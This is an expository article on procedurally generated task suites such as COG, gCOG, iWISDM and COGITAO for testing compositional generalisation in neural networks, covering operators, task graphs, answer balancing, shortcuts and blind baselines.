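# Procedurally Generated Task Suites for Testing Compositional Generalisation in Neural Networks

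## What compositional task suites are

A compositional task suite is a program that builds many tasks out of a few basic functions and produces the stimuli, instructions and correct answers for each one. Researchers use these suites to test neural networks for compositional generalisation, the ability to perform correctly on new combinations of parts that each appeared somewhere in training. They train a network on some combinations of the functions, test it on others, and compare the scores.

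*IWISDM* (Lei, Bai and colleagues, 2024) includes one such task. A viewer sees four pictures in a row, each with one object in it. If the first and third objects belong to the same category, the viewer has to say whether the second and third do as well. If they don't, the viewer has to say whether the second and fourth do. For example, if the pictures show a car, a plane, a car and a plane, the first and third match, so the viewer compares the second and third, and the answer is "no". If a desk replaces the first car, the first and third no longer match, so the viewer compares the second and fourth, and the answer is "yes".

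The same rule structure works with other attributes and frames. Each of its three comparisons has three slots to fill: which two of the four frames to compare (six possible pairs), which of two attributes to use (say, category or location), and whether to look for "same" or "not same". That gives 6 × 2 × 2 = 24 versions of each comparison and 24³ = 13,824 versions of the whole rule. Some are pointless because both branches are identical, and some duplicate others. Thousands remain, and a short program can write them all.

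### Operators, task graphs and trials

An operator (called a module, primitive or transformation in some papers) is one of the basic functions that make up a task. The four-picture task needs four kinds of operator. Select picks an object out of a frame, GetCategory returns that object's category, and IsSame returns true if two values are the same and false otherwise. Switch is an if-then-else operator that passes on the result of one of two branches, depending on a true-or-false value.

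A task graph consists of the operators of one task and the links that pass outputs between them. In the example, the output of one IsSame determines which of the other two IsSame operators supplies the Switch's answer. The links run one way and never loop back, so a computer can always work through the graph from the pictures to the answer. A generator's task space is the set of all graphs that its operators and joining rules allow, and it grows quickly. *A Dataset and Architecture for Visual Reasoning with a Working Memory* (Yang, Ganichev and colleagues, 2018) introduced COG, a generator with only 44 task graphs, yet filling in their colours, shapes and other attributes gives more than two trillion versions. iWISDM, gCOG and COGITAO are later generators of the same kind.

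A trial is one concrete stimulus sequence with its instruction and correct answer. Lei and colleagues write the whole process as a function:

$$\mathbf{f}, i, \mathbf{r} = \text{iWISDM}(G)$$

Here G is the task graph, **f** the sequence of frames, i the instruction in English, and **r** the correct action at each frame. One graph can generate any number of trials, each with new pictures.

The experimenter then chooses a split, which divides the tasks or trials into a training set and a test set. In-distribution (ID) accuracy is the network's accuracy on new trials of the task combinations used in training, such as new pictures with familiar rules. Out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is its accuracy on trials from a different distribution, which could mean new kinds of pictures, longer sequences or new rules. An OOD score is hard to interpret unless the experimenter states what differs and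 reports the ID score too. For example, if a network scores 98% ID and 55% OOD on yes-or-no tasks where guessing earns 50%, it has learned the training tasks but can't carry the parts over to new ones. If it also scored 55% ID, it would have failed to learn the training tasks, and the experimenter could conclude nothing about recombination.

### Systematicity, productivity and other senses

Compositional generalisation takes more than one form. Systematicity is generalising to new combinations of the same size as those in training. For example, a network might train on Switch tasks that compare categories and on location comparisons without Switch, then be tested on Switch tasks that compare locations. Productivity is generalising to longer or deeper combinations. For example, a network might train only on tasks with a single Switch, then be tested on a task where one branch of a Switch contains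 another Switch.

Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues separated these senses in *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) because researchers who disagreed about whether networks are compositional were often testing different things. They added three more senses from linguistics and philosophy. Substitutivity means that replacing a part with a synonym leaves the result unchanged. They test it with artificial synonyms, some of which appear in the training data only in very short sequences. Localism means that the value of a whole depends only on the values of its immediate parts, regardless of how those values were computed. For example, 14 − (2 + 3) equals 14 − 5. They test it by comparing a model's output on a whole expression with its output when the experimenter forces it to process the pieces separately first.

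The last sense, overgeneralisation, counts a kind of mistake as evidence that the learner has generalised. A child who says "goed" instead of "went" seems to have learned a rule and applied it to an exception. Hupkes and colleagues test for this in networks by putting exceptions into the training data and watching whether a model applies the general rule to them before it learns them one by one.

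### The philosophers' argument and SCAN

The practice of testing on withheld combinations grew out of a debate about the mind. In the 1980s, many cognitive scientists adopted connectionist models, which are networks of simple units joined by weighted connections and the predecessors of today's neural networks. In 1988, Fodor and Pylyshyn argued in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* that the mind could not be such a network, at least at the level where its states represent things.

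Fodor and Pylyshyn start from the premise that anyone who knows English and can say that John loves the girl can also say that the girl loves John. Someone who had only memorised a phrase book might be able to say one and not the other, because you can learn any part of a phrase book without the rest. They argue that the best explanation for speakers' ability is that both sentences, and both thoughts, consist of the same parts in different arrangements, so whoever can build one can build the other. On their account, connectionist representations have no parts in this sense, so a network could have one thought without the other.

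They chose systematicity as their premise because it doesn't require anyone to believe in unlimited abilities. An older argument started from productivity, the claim that there is in principle no limit to the sentences a person can understand. Connectionists denied this, pointing to how quickly people get lost in sentences like "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved".

Even if nothing in a network's design guarantees systematic behaviour, training might still produce it. The philosopher Gareth Evans had already described a way to test for this, which *From Frege to ChatGPT* (Russin, Williams and colleagues, 2024) recounts. A toy language with ten names and ten predicates has a hundred sentences. A speaker might know the twenty words and how to join them, or might know a hundred unrelated facts, and performance on the hundred sentences won't distinguish the two. The test is to teach the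 speaker one sentence with a new name in it, then see whether they understand the name with the other nine predicates without further teaching.

In *Generalization without Systematicity*, Lake and Baroni (2017) ran a similar test on recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and were then the leading systems for machine translation. Their dataset, SCAN, pairs commands in simplified English with sequences of actions. For example, "jump left" becomes a left turn and a jump, and "walk around right" becomes a right turn and a step, repeated four times. The grammar generates 20,910 commands from 13 words. Lake and Baroni trained each of 180 network configurations five times.

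With a random split that used 80% of the commands for training, the best configuration got 99.8% of the test commands right. The configuration that did best overall still got about 93% right after training on only 4% of the commands. The networks did generalise to unseen commands, but with a random split they had already trained many times on almost every phrase as part of other commands.

Lake and Baroni then trained the networks on every command built on the other verbs, but included "jump" only by itself, repeated until it made up about a tenth of all training presentations. The test commands used "jump" in combinations such as "jump twice" and "jump opposite left and run twice". The configuration that did best on this test got 1.2% right, and the best overall configuration got 0.08%. When "turn left" was withheld in the same way, accuracy was about 90%. Lake and Baroni attribute the difference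 to where each action appears in the training outputs. The left-turn action occurs throughout the training data, for instance as part of "walk left", while the jump action occurs only in response to "jump" by itself. The networks' internal states are consistent with this explanation. On a scale where 1 means identical direction, "run" had a similarity of 0.73 to "look", while the nearest neighbour of "jump" was "run", at 0.15.

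| Split of SCAN commands | What differs at test | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random, 80% for training | Whole command is new, phrases familiar | 99.8% |
| "Turn left" only alone in training | "Turn left" inside longer commands | 90.3% |
| Up to 22 actions in training | Sequences of 24 to 48 actions | 20.8% |
| "Jump" only alone in training | "Jump" inside longer commands | 1.2% |

One network correctly executed "jump right and turn left twice" but failed on the shorter "jump right and turn left". Accuracy on the "jump" test also depended on how many composed "jump" commands were in the training set. With 8, accuracy on the others rose to 38.3%, and with 32 it reached 88.4%. Lake and Baroni concluded that the networks could not extract systematic rules. They granted that the result could also be read as a reminder that training and test data should come from the same distribution, but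 replied that people cope with such shifts when they know the rules. They suspected that people would have no trouble with the "jump" test, but did not measure this.

*Rearranging the Familiar* (2018), a follow-up from the same group, tested new arrangements of words the networks had already learned well, and found more generalisation than before but still no reliable use of rules. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) disputed that SCAN necessarily tests strong generalisation. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) reported an architecture that substantially outperformed other recurrent networks on the dataset. The 0.08% figure therefore describes small networks from 2017 that were trained from scratch. Russin and colleagues highlight two ways researchers have since overcome such failures. One is building helpful structure into the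 network, and the other is metalearning, which trains a network on many related learning problems so that it gets better at learning new ones.

### The laboratory tasks

SCAN uses only text. The pictures, delays and memory demands in a suite like iWISDM come mainly from three kinds of experiment on people and animals.

In a delayed match-to-sample task, the subject sees a sample, waits, and then has to find or recognise the matching item. In *Delayed Matching in the Pigeon* (1959), Blough showed pigeons a flickering or steady light and, up to ten seconds later, rewarded them for pecking whichever of two keys matched it.

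In an n-back task, the subject watches a stream of items and judges whether each one matches the item n steps earlier. In the 2-back version, the subject must therefore hold the last two items in mind and discard the older one at every step.

In a contextual decision-making task, a cue determines which of two rules applies to the same stimulus. In *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex*, Mante, Sussillo and colleagues (2013) trained two monkeys to judge either the motion or the colour of a cloud of dots, depending on the appearance of the fixation point.

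Lei and colleagues draw all three as task graphs, and the graphs are similar. Delayed matching takes two Selects, two attribute readings and an IsSame. The n-back task repeats that graph along the stream. Contextual decision-making adds a Switch. The four-picture task at the start of this section is a contextual decision-making task in which a comparison between two objects serves as the cue. Yang and colleagues likewise designed COG to include variants of tasks from human and animal research, partly because that research provides measurements to compare with a network's.

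Blough's birds also illustrate a problem that comes with the inheritance. One pigeon matched correctly more than 90% of the time, even after a ten-second delay. Blough watched it through a window in the box and saw that after a flickering sample it backed away and waved its head until the keys lit up, while after a steady one it pecked at the sample bar during the delay. When it slipped from waving into pecking, it almost always chose the wrong key. Its own movements had replaced the light as the signal, which Blough could not have learned from the percentage of correct pecks.

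### Why researchers generate the tasks

Compositional skill is hard to judge from results on everyday text and photographs, though these would seem a more natural place to look for it. Hupkes and colleagues point out that a network may fail because its training data did too little to push it towards a compositional solution, or succeed by memorising or using rules of thumb. Yang and colleagues make a similar complaint about collections of questions on photographs, where networks can score well from statistical regularities without working through the logic of the question. Such a rule, simpler than the intended task but still good for a high score, is called a shortcut.

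An experimenter who generates the training set knows exactly what it contains, whereas it is hard to tell whether a phrase, or something very like it, occurs in a billion words of web text. Lake and Baroni knew exactly which commands contained "jump" because they had decided which ones would. The correct answers are just as certain, since the program computes them from the task graph. This matters more as tasks get longer. Lei and colleagues note that multistep tasks with known answers are hard to collect by hand, and that human ratings vary considerably between people.

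Procedural generation also lets an experimenter change one factor while holding the others fixed. COG has separate settings for the number of images in a trial, how long the network must remember an object, and the number of distractors, which are objects irrelevant to the answer. If accuracy drops when only the memory setting changes, a harder rule or more distractors can't be the cause.

Generated data can have regularities of their own, though. If a poorly designed program makes "no" the right answer on 70% of trials, a network that always answers "no" scores 70% without using the pictures.

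## Choosing operators and the rules that join them

An experimenter building a suite starts by choosing a set of operators and the rules for connecting them. These choices determine the task space, and therefore which combinations the experimenter can later withhold from training. The four generators differ in their operators and rules.

| Generator | Operators | Form of a task | Limit on size |
|---|---|---|---|
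| COG | 8 | Graph without loops | 2 to 11 operators, at most one Switch |
| gCOG | 8, plus an if-then-else connector | Binary tree | None |
| iWISDM | Select, Switch, a constant, a family of Get operators and 5 Boolean operators | Graph without loops | The experimenter's settings |
| COGITAO | 28 | Chain | The size of the grid |

### Input and output types

COG's eight operators are Select, GetColor, GetShape, GetLoc, Exist, Equal, And and Switch. Each accepts and returns particular types of data, such as a set of objects, a colour or a Boolean (a true-or-false value). Select takes a set of objects and returns those that fit a description, which can include a colour, a shape, a region of the image and a time. The three Get operators return a property of one object. Exist returns true if a set contains anything, and Equal returns true if two colours or two shapes match.

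Types determine which operators can connect. The And operator accepts only Booleans, so it can take its inputs from Exist or Equal but not from GetColor. One operator's output can also set a parameter of another. To answer "is there a square with the colour of the latest circle?", a Select finds the circle, GetColor reads its colour, a second Select looks for squares of that colour, and Exist reports whether there are any.

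Type rules don't exclude every senseless task. GetColor needs exactly one object, but Select may return three. GetColor then returns an "invalid" value, which passes up the graph to the answer, and Yang and colleagues don't train the network on that image.

iWISDM builds on COG's code and adds Or, NotSame (the opposite of IsSame) and CONST, which holds a fixed value such as "top left" for a comparison. Each operator has its own list of permitted neighbours. A Get operator must read from a Select, for example, and a Switch must take its condition from a Boolean operator.

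COGITAO has no need for such lists. Taoudi-Benchekroun, Troyan and colleagues (2026), in *COGITAO*, use operators that change coloured objects on a grid, and the network has to draw the resulting grid. The 28 transformations fall into ten families:

- translate by one cell (up, down, left or right)
- mirror (horizontally or vertically)
- rotate by 90 degrees
- crop (one of four sides, or the whole outline)
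- change colour to the next of nine colours
- fill holes (in the same or a different colour)
- empty the inside
- extend the outline (in the same or a different colour)
- pad (one of four sides, or all round)
- duplicate (in one of four directions, or into four copies)

Every transformation takes an object and returns an object, so any of them can follow any other, as Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues required. An experimenter can therefore withhold any of the 28 × 28 = 784 ordered pairs and still show the network both transformations in both positions, using other pairs. In a typed suite, some pairs can never occur, which leaves fewer to withhold.

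COGITAO omits operators that return true or false, so its tasks can't include conditions. The suite therefore can't test whether a network uses one result to decide what to do next. COG, gCOG and iWISDM can test this because their types include Booleans.

The grid also limits the rule in practice. An object six rows high needs 24 rows if the generator duplicates it upwards twice, which is too many for the 20 × 20 grid in Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues' composition experiments. If an object leaves the grid or collides with another, the generator discards the trial and starts again, so some legal chains yield few trials or none.

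Networks must also be able to learn each operator on its own. If a network can't rotate an object, its failure to rotate and then crop one isn't evidence that it can't combine operators. Yang and colleagues chose operators that are straightforward for people, and give an object's area as an example of a property that would not be. Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues instead measured learnability in networks, by training them on one transformation from each family. With 10,000 training examples, a plain transformer (the network design behind today's language models) got 100% of test grids right for translation and 0% for rotation. With 100,000, it got 96.9% right for rotation. The researchers conclude that the networks can learn every transformation in COGITAO, though they tested only 10 of the 28 and assumed that each represented its family.

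### Graphs, trees and chains

In a COG or iWISDM graph, one operator's output can go to several others. The four-picture task compares the third object with the first and, if they match, with the second. A graph needs only one Select for the third object, whereas a tree needs two because each of its operators passes its output to just one other.

Ito, Dan and colleagues (2024) restricted gCOG to binary trees in *On the Generalization Capacity of Neural Networks during Generic Multimodal Reasoning*, so that every task has a single order in which to work through its operators. Each operator also does more than a COG operator, because it finds its own object. The stimulus is a 10 × 10 grid of coloured letters. Exist reports whether a given object, such as a red "a", is present. GetColor returns the colour of a given letter, GetShape the letter of a given colour, and GetLocation the position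 of a given object. The other four, SumEven, SumOdd, ProductEven and ProductOdd, report whether the sum or product of an object's two coordinates is even or odd.

A single operator is a tree of depth 1. *Generic COG (gCOG)*, IBM's code page for the project, describes the connector used to build larger trees. The connector takes a Boolean and leads to the left branch if it is true and the right branch if it is false. One conditional has depth 3, because the condition, the connector and the branches each take up a level. A second conditional inside a branch brings the depth to 5, and a third inside the second brings it to 7.

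In gCOG, GetColor, GetShape and GetLocation can appear only at the ends of a tree, since a condition has to be true or false. The two branches of a condition needn't return the same type, so one might return a colour and the other a position. Networks trained on gCOG therefore choose among 138 answers: true and false, 10 colours, 26 letters and 100 positions.

COG allows only one Switch per task because it writes each instruction by joining pieces of text, and instructions with several Switches sound unnatural. Ito and colleagues removed this limit to test productivity.

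Results on deeper trees are harder to interpret because these trees also have longer instructions and involve more objects, so a network might fail on them for reasons other than composition. Yang and colleagues trained 440 networks on COG and found that they took longer to reach 80% accuracy on tasks with more operators, even though no COG task has more than 11 operators.

Readers also can't compare depths across generators. Only one branch of a conditional affects the answer, so solving a gCOG tree of depth 7 takes at most four operators, three for the conditions and one for the final answer. In a COGITAO chain of depth 7, the network has to get all seven transformations right. iWISDM measures depth as the number of links on the longest path from the final operator, so even a task that joins two comparisons with And has depth 3 (And to IsSame, IsSame to GetCategory, GetCategory to Select).

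### Drawing task graphs with AutoTask

Yang and colleagues fixed COG's 44 task graphs in advance. iWISDM lets the experimenter build a graph by hand, which suits a classic task such as n-back, or generate random graphs with a procedure called AutoTask. The experimenter gives AutoTask the set of operators to use and the maximum depth, number of operators and number of Switches. AutoTask also uses a connectivity dictionary, which lists the operators that each operator can accept as inputs. Lei and colleagues describe a recursive procedure that starts at the answer and works back towards the pictures.

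Suppose the set contains And, IsSame, NotSame, GetCategory, GetLocation and Select, and the greatest depth is 4. One run might go like this:

1. AutoTask draws And as the root, the operator that produces the answer, at depth 0.
2. It looks up And in the dictionary, which permits And, Or, IsSame and NotSame as inputs. Or isn't in the set. For the two inputs at depth 1 it draws another And and an IsSame.
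3. It moves to the new And, whose inputs will sit at depth 2. A comparison needs two more levels below it, one for a Get and one for a Select, and so ends exactly at depth 4. A further And would need three. AutoTask therefore drops And from the options and draws an IsSame and a NotSame.
4. It gives each of the three comparisons two Get operators of the same kind, such as two GetCategory operators.
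5. It gives each Get a Select. A Select needs no further input, so the recursion ends.

The finished graph has 17 operators: two Ands, three comparisons, six Gets and six Selects. It represents an instruction such as "category of object 1 equals category of object 2, and location of object 3 does not equal location of object 1, and category of object 2 equals category of object 4". AutoTask determines only which operators connect, and iWISDM chooses the frames and objects when it fits stimuli to the graph.

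Without the rule in step 3, the procedure could keep drawing Ands until it hit the limit and leave some without inputs. Near the limit, AutoTask permits only the operators that can finish soonest, so every draw ends in a task that runs. The dictionary also makes the suite easy to extend. To add an operator that counts objects, for example, a researcher writes its code and adds an entry listing its permitted neighbours.

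Lei and colleagues used these settings to define benchmarks at three levels of complexity. Low-complexity tasks have exactly one And or Or, no Switch, and yes-or-no answers. Medium-complexity tasks add a Switch. High-complexity tasks have one or two Ands or Ors and a Switch, and their answers can also be a category or a location. An experimenter stores such settings in a file, and their software then generates as many random tasks as requested.

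Random drawing doesn't make all tasks equally likely, however. Suppose the operator set and depth limit are the same, the root is And, and only the And, IsSame and NotSame operators are considered. Each input to the root can be IsSame, NotSame, or an And over two comparisons, which has 2 × 2 = 4 forms. That gives 6 possibilities per input and 6 × 6 = 36 arrangements. If AutoTask gives each permitted operator an equal chance, both inputs are comparisons in 2/3 × 2/3 = 44% of draws, though only 4 of the 36 arrangements have that form. The 16 arrangements with an And at both inputs make up just 11% of draws. A test set drawn this way would consist mostly of the simpler tasks, so an experimenter who wants a balanced set should draw a fixed number from each level of complexity.

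### When operators overlap

COGITAO's other rule is that no transformation may be systematically equivalent to a combination of others. For example, Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues left out a transformation that moves an object up and to the right, because "translate up" followed by "translate right" always does the same thing. If a suite included it, an experimenter could withhold the two-step combination from training and still train the network on the same function under another name.

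They allow two chains to give the same result on some objects. For example, mirroring a symmetric object can give the same picture as rotating it twice. They count the rule as satisfied because this doesn't happen with asymmetric objects.

On a strict reading, though, one pair of transformations breaks it. Flipping any pattern left to right gives the same result as flipping it top to bottom and then rotating it by 90 degrees twice, so one mirror transformation is a combination of the other and rotation. This does not affect Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues' composition experiments, which never use both mirrors together, but it would matter to someone who trained on both mirrors and then tested on chains of three transformations.

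The rule also allows many different chains to have the same effect. For example, "up, left" and "left, up" put the object in the same place, as do "up, down" and "right, left". The four translations form 16 ordered pairs but produce only nine different movements, counting no movement as one of them.

gCOG has overlap built in. SumOdd is true exactly when SumEven is false, so "if the sum is even, do X, otherwise do Y" is the same task as "if the sum is odd, do Y, otherwise do X". Overlap of this kind has a use. An experimenter can check whether a network that has learned one wording gives the same answers to the other, which is close to what Hupkes and colleagues mean by substitutivity. It costs something when the experimenter treats the two wordings as different tasks and puts one in the training set and the other in the test set.

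### Counting task spaces

Papers often report the size of a task space as a measure of how much a suite can test. Ito and colleagues multiply 8 operators by 26 letters and 10 colours to get 2,080 single tasks. For trees with one conditional they report 5,624,320,000, and the calculation behind that figure is simple. Five of the eight operators return true or false, so there are 5 × 260 = 1,300 possible conditions, and each branch can hold any of the 2,080 single tasks:

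$$1{,}300 \times 2{,}080 \times 2{,}080 = 5{,}624{,}320{,}000$$

The same method gives about 4 × 10²² full trees of depth 5, in which both branches are themselves conditionals.

These figures count task names, and several names can belong to one function. "Get the color of the a" specifies only a letter, so GetColor has 26 versions rather than 260. GetShape specifies only a colour and has 10. That leaves 6 × 260 + 26 + 10 = 1,596 single tasks and about 3.3 billion trees with one conditional. The even and odd operators pair off as described above, which reduces the conditions that need counting from 1,300 to 780. The total falls to about 2.0 billion, roughly a third of the reported figure. Some repeats remain, such as trees with the same task in both branches.

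A task count can also be too low. IBM's code for gCOG lets the four even-or-odd operators take two objects. In one such task, the network must decide whether all the coordinates of a red "c" and a blue "k" add up to an even number. There are 33,670 pairs of different objects, so the two-object versions would add 134,680 single tasks to the 2,080.

Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues calculate that COGITAO has 28ᵏ chains of length k. They print 28⁵ ≈ 1.7 × 10⁸, or 170 million, but 28⁵ is 17,210,368, about 17 million. This is still consistent with their claim that the generator can create millions of tasks. They correctly call the formula a theoretical upper bound, since it counts "up, left" and "left, up" separately and includes chains that don't fit on the grid.

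Papers also differ in what they count as a separate task. Yang and colleagues count "select the current red object" and "select the latest red object" as versions of one task, because only the details differ, but they count selecting a red object and selecting a circle as different tasks. By this convention, COG has 44 tasks and trillions of versions. If Ito and colleagues had likewise ignored which letters and colours a task mentions, gCOG would have 8 single tasks and 5 × 8 × 8 = 320 tasks with one conditional, instead of 5.6 billion. For studying how networks recombine operators, 320 is more informative, since most of the 5.6 billion differ only in which letter or colour they mention.

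### A worked suite of 32 tasks

A much smaller suite shows these choices at a scale where a person can check every task. Each trial has two frames, and each frame contains one coloured shape. Four tests compare the frames:

- same colour
- different colour
- same shape
- different shape

A task joins two tests with And or Or. For example, the answer to "same colour And same shape" is "yes" only if the two objects match in both respects. If the first frame shows a red circle and the second a red square, the answer is "no", but the answer to "same colour Or same shape" is "yes". Any of the four tests can go in either position, and the same test can fill both, so there are 4 × 4 = 16 ordered pairs of tests and 16 × 2 = 32 task names.

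The suite needs only Select, GetColor, GetShape, IsSame, NotSame, And and Or. "Same colour And same shape" needs nine operators as a graph: two Selects, four Gets, two IsSames and an And. It needs eleven as a tree, because each Get requires its own Select.

Under the type rules, And and Or accept only the results of tests, so every name is a meaningful question and either connective can join any two tests in either order. For example, an experimenter can withhold "same colour And different shape" while training on both tests in other tasks and on And with other pairs of tests.

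All 32 tasks have the same depth, so the suite can test systematicity but not productivity. To test productivity as well, the experimenter could let each input to And and Or be either one of the 4 tests or one of the 32 tasks. This gives 36 × 36 × 2 = 2,592 names, and the experimenter could train on the original 32 and test on the rest. The larger task space would be tedious to check by hand.

The operators overlap on purpose. "Different colour" is the opposite of "same colour", and reversing the order of two tests never changes the answer, so the 32 names describe far fewer functions. COGITAO's second rule would exclude some of this repetition, but keeping it makes the suite useful for showing how a withheld task can appear in training under another name.

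## Generating stimuli for each task

The simplest way to generate pictures for a task graph is to draw objects at random and compute the answer from the graph's rule, but this makes the answers very uneven. In the worked suite, if each of the two objects has one of ten colours and one of ten shapes, two random objects share a colour in 10% of trials and a shape in 10%. "Same colour And same shape" is therefore true in only 1% of trials, so a network that always answers "no" scores 99%.

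| Tests | "Yes" with And | "Yes" with Or |
|---|---|---|
| Same colour, same shape | 1% | 19% |
| Same colour, different shape | 9% | 91% |
| Different colour, same shape | 9% | 91% |
| Different colour, different shape | 81% | 99% |

The more common answer changes from task to task, so no single answer works for all of them. But a network could learn the more common answer to each instruction and average about 93% over all 32 tasks without using the pictures.

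One way to balance the answers is rejection sampling, which draws random trials and discards the surplus. For "same colour And same shape", the generator would need about 100 draws for each "yes", and each further test with a 10% chance of being true would multiply that by ten. COG, gCOG and iWISDM avoid the extra draws by choosing the answer first and building the pictures to fit it.

### Working backwards from the answer

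Yang and colleagues developed this method for COG. The generator works backwards through the task's operators and frames. For example, the question might be "is there a square with the colour of the latest circle?", and the generator might have randomly chosen "no" as the answer for the last frame.

1. Exist has to return false, so the Select that looks for squares has to return nothing.
2. The generator picks a colour, say red. The current frame must not contain a red square, so the generator adds an object that differs from one in a single attribute, such as a red triangle or a blue square.
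3. GetColor has to return red, so the Select that looks for the latest circle has to return a red one.
4. The generator searches the current frame and earlier ones for a red circle, as far back as the memory setting allows. If it finds none, it adds one at a random distance within that limit.
5. It moves to the frame before, which has an answer of its own, and repeats the process. Where an object already in place will serve, it adds nothing.
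6. It scatters distractors over the frames and deletes any that interfere, such as a red square in the last frame or a blue circle that appears after the red one.

The near miss in step 2 prevents the network from answering some questions by counting objects. If the generator left the square out instead, "no" frames would contain fewer objects than "yes" frames. Because the near miss differs in only one attribute, the network also has to check both colour and shape.

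Each operator has its own rule for passing requirements down. The generator gives Equal's two inputs the same value if Equal has to return true, and different values if it has to return false. If And has to return true, both inputs must be true. COG can't set a required answer for Switch, so it instead makes Switch's condition true or false at random. Yang and colleagues generated 39 of the 44 tasks this way. They designed the image sequences by hand for the other five, which closely copy laboratory experiments.

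The method fails when no picture fits the intended answer. In the worked suite, "same colour And different colour" is never true and "same colour Or different colour" always is. Eight of the 32 tasks have only one possible answer, so no generator can balance their answers. A network that learns the fixed answers scores 100% on these tasks, so experimenters should drop them or score them separately.

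### Making sure the question has one answer

Badly chosen distractors can make a question ambiguous or too easy. *CLEVR* (Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues, 2016) pairs pictures of cubes, spheres and cylinders with automatically generated questions, such as "What color is the cube to the right of the sphere?" Johnson and colleagues call this question ill-posed if several cubes stand to the right of the sphere, since it then has no single answer. If the scene contains only one cube, they call the question degenerate, since a network can ignore the sphere and still be right.

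gCOG's generator rules out ill-posed questions. It writes the instruction first, decides which branch each condition will take, and then adds objects from the bottom of the tree upwards. Ito and colleagues guarantee that each operator has at most one matching object. If the task is to get the colour of the "a", the grid contains exactly one "a". If the task is to say whether a red "a" exists, the grid contains one red "a" or none.

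This guarantee doesn't prevent degenerate questions. If the task is to locate the red "a" and the grid has no other "a", a network can find it by letter alone. A generator can prevent this by always including a blue "a" and a red "b" among the distractors.

iWISDM has a harder problem because its instructions refer to objects by number, as in "category of object 4". With several objects in the frame, the network needs to know which one is object 4. Lei and colleagues identify it by an attribute that the task doesn't otherwise use. In one of their trials, the instruction places object 4 at the top left and then asks only about its category and identity. No distractor in that frame may sit at the top left. A task that already uses every attribute of an object leaves nothing to identify it by, and the extra description also gives the network one more thing to do, namely to find the object by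 location.

### Shortcuts that survive balancing

Even if half the answers are "yes" and half "no", a network can score well above 50% by using a rule that is too simple. In the task "same colour And same shape", both attributes match on every "yes" trial, while on "no" trials only the colour matches, only the shape matches, or neither does. A network that ignores shape and answers "yes" whenever the colours match gets every "yes" trial right and fails only on the "no" trials where the colour matches and the shape doesn't.

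If the generator spreads the "no" trials evenly over the three kinds, those failures make up one sixth of all trials, and the network scores 83%. If it uses only the two near misses, the failures make up a quarter, and the network scores 75%.

COG's mix lies between these. When And has to return false, COG makes only the first input true in 41.4% of cases, only the second in 41.4%, and neither in 17.2%. Yang and colleagues chose these shares to make the two inputs statistically independent. Overall, each input is true with probability √0.5, about 0.71, and both are true half the time.

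| "No" trials with only colour matching | Only shape matching | Neither matching | Score from colour alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 83% |
| 41.4% | 41.4% | 17.2% | 79% |
| 50% | 50% | 0% | 75% |

When half the answers are "yes", no mix of "no" trials can keep the scores for colour alone and shape alone both below 75%. Let *a* be the share of "no" trials where only the colour matches and *b* the share where only the shape matches. Colour alone scores 1 − *a*/2 and shape alone scores 1 − *b*/2. Since *a* and *b* add up to at most 1, at least one of them is ½ or less, and the corresponding rule scores at least 75%. An experimenter can lower this to 67% only by making "yes" the answer on a third of trials, and then a network that always answers "no" also scores 67%.

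If every mismatched pair is a near miss, the two objects never differ in both attributes, so the rule "answer yes if the two tests agree" scores 100%, although it gives the wrong answer for a red circle and a blue square. It is therefore worth including some trials where neither attribute matches, even though they raise the colour-only rule's score.

The baseline for this task is therefore 75% to 83%, depending on the mix, rather than 50%. Where the baseline is 83%, a network that scores 80% does worse than a rule that ignores shape. Reporting accuracy separately for each kind of trial shows whether a network is using colour alone, whatever the mix, because such a network scores 100% on three of the four kinds and 0% on the fourth.

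### Blind baselines

Larger tasks have too many possible shortcuts to list by hand, so researchers measure a blind baseline, which is how well a model does when part of the input is missing. If a model scores well without the pictures, it can predict the answers from the questions alone.

Johnson and colleagues, who built CLEVR, ran two such checks after using rejection sampling to make the answers roughly even within each of its 90 question families, which are groups of questions with the same structure and wording. One baseline gave the most frequent training answer for each type of question, and the other was a recurrent network trained on the wording alone. Both scored close to 12.5% on questions about colour, which have eight possible answers, and close to 33.3% on questions about shape, which have three, so the wording of these questions revealed almost nothing about the answers.

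Over all question types, the most-frequent-answer baseline scored 41.8%, a figure Yang and colleagues list beside the scores of later networks. Much of this comes from yes-or-no questions, where guessing is right half the time. The scenes contain up to ten objects, so the baseline would score about 9% on counting questions if the answers were spread evenly from 0 to 10. It scored 34.6%, which means that about a third of these questions had the same answer. One network in the list reached 76.6%, which closes about 60% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score.

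In gCOG, a network chooses among 138 answers, so a blind guess might seem to earn less than 1%. Ito and colleagues put chance at 33.1% in their test on single operators. Anyone who reads the operator and then guesses among the answers it can give gets the same figure. Five of the eight operators return true or false, and the others return one of 10 colours, 26 letters or 100 positions:

$$\frac{1}{8}\left(5 \times \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{10} + \frac{1}{26} + \frac{1}{100}\right) \approx 0.331$$

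Multiple-choice tasks also need a check on the answer options. The 2019 dataset RAVEN contains puzzles modelled on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a reasoning test for people. Each puzzle shows a three-by-three grid of patterns with the last one missing, along with eight candidate answers. The generator made each wrong candidate by changing one attribute of the right one. If the right answer was a large grey triangle, the wrong ones might include a small grey triangle, a large black triangle and a large grey pentagon. For each attribute, most candidates therefore had the right value, so a network could find the answer without the grid by picking the most common value of each. Networks that Hu and colleagues trained on the eight candidates alone scored far above the 12.5% expected from guessing.

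I-RAVEN, a repaired version of RAVEN released in 2021, builds the candidate answers by repeated doubling. The generator starts with the right answer and makes a copy with one attribute changed, such as a small triangle instead of a large one. It then copies both with a second attribute changed, and copies all four with a third changed. Each changed attribute ends up with two values, each shared by four of the eight candidates, so the right answer no longer stands out.

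### Tokens, grids and rendered objects

The same task graph can produce very different stimuli. In their gCOG experiments, Ito and colleagues gave networks 100 tokens instead of a picture, one for each grid position, encoding the colour and letter found there. They reason that a network that can't recombine operators with such simple tokens is unlikely to manage it with images. But a network that succeeds with tokens might still fail to recognise the objects in a picture.

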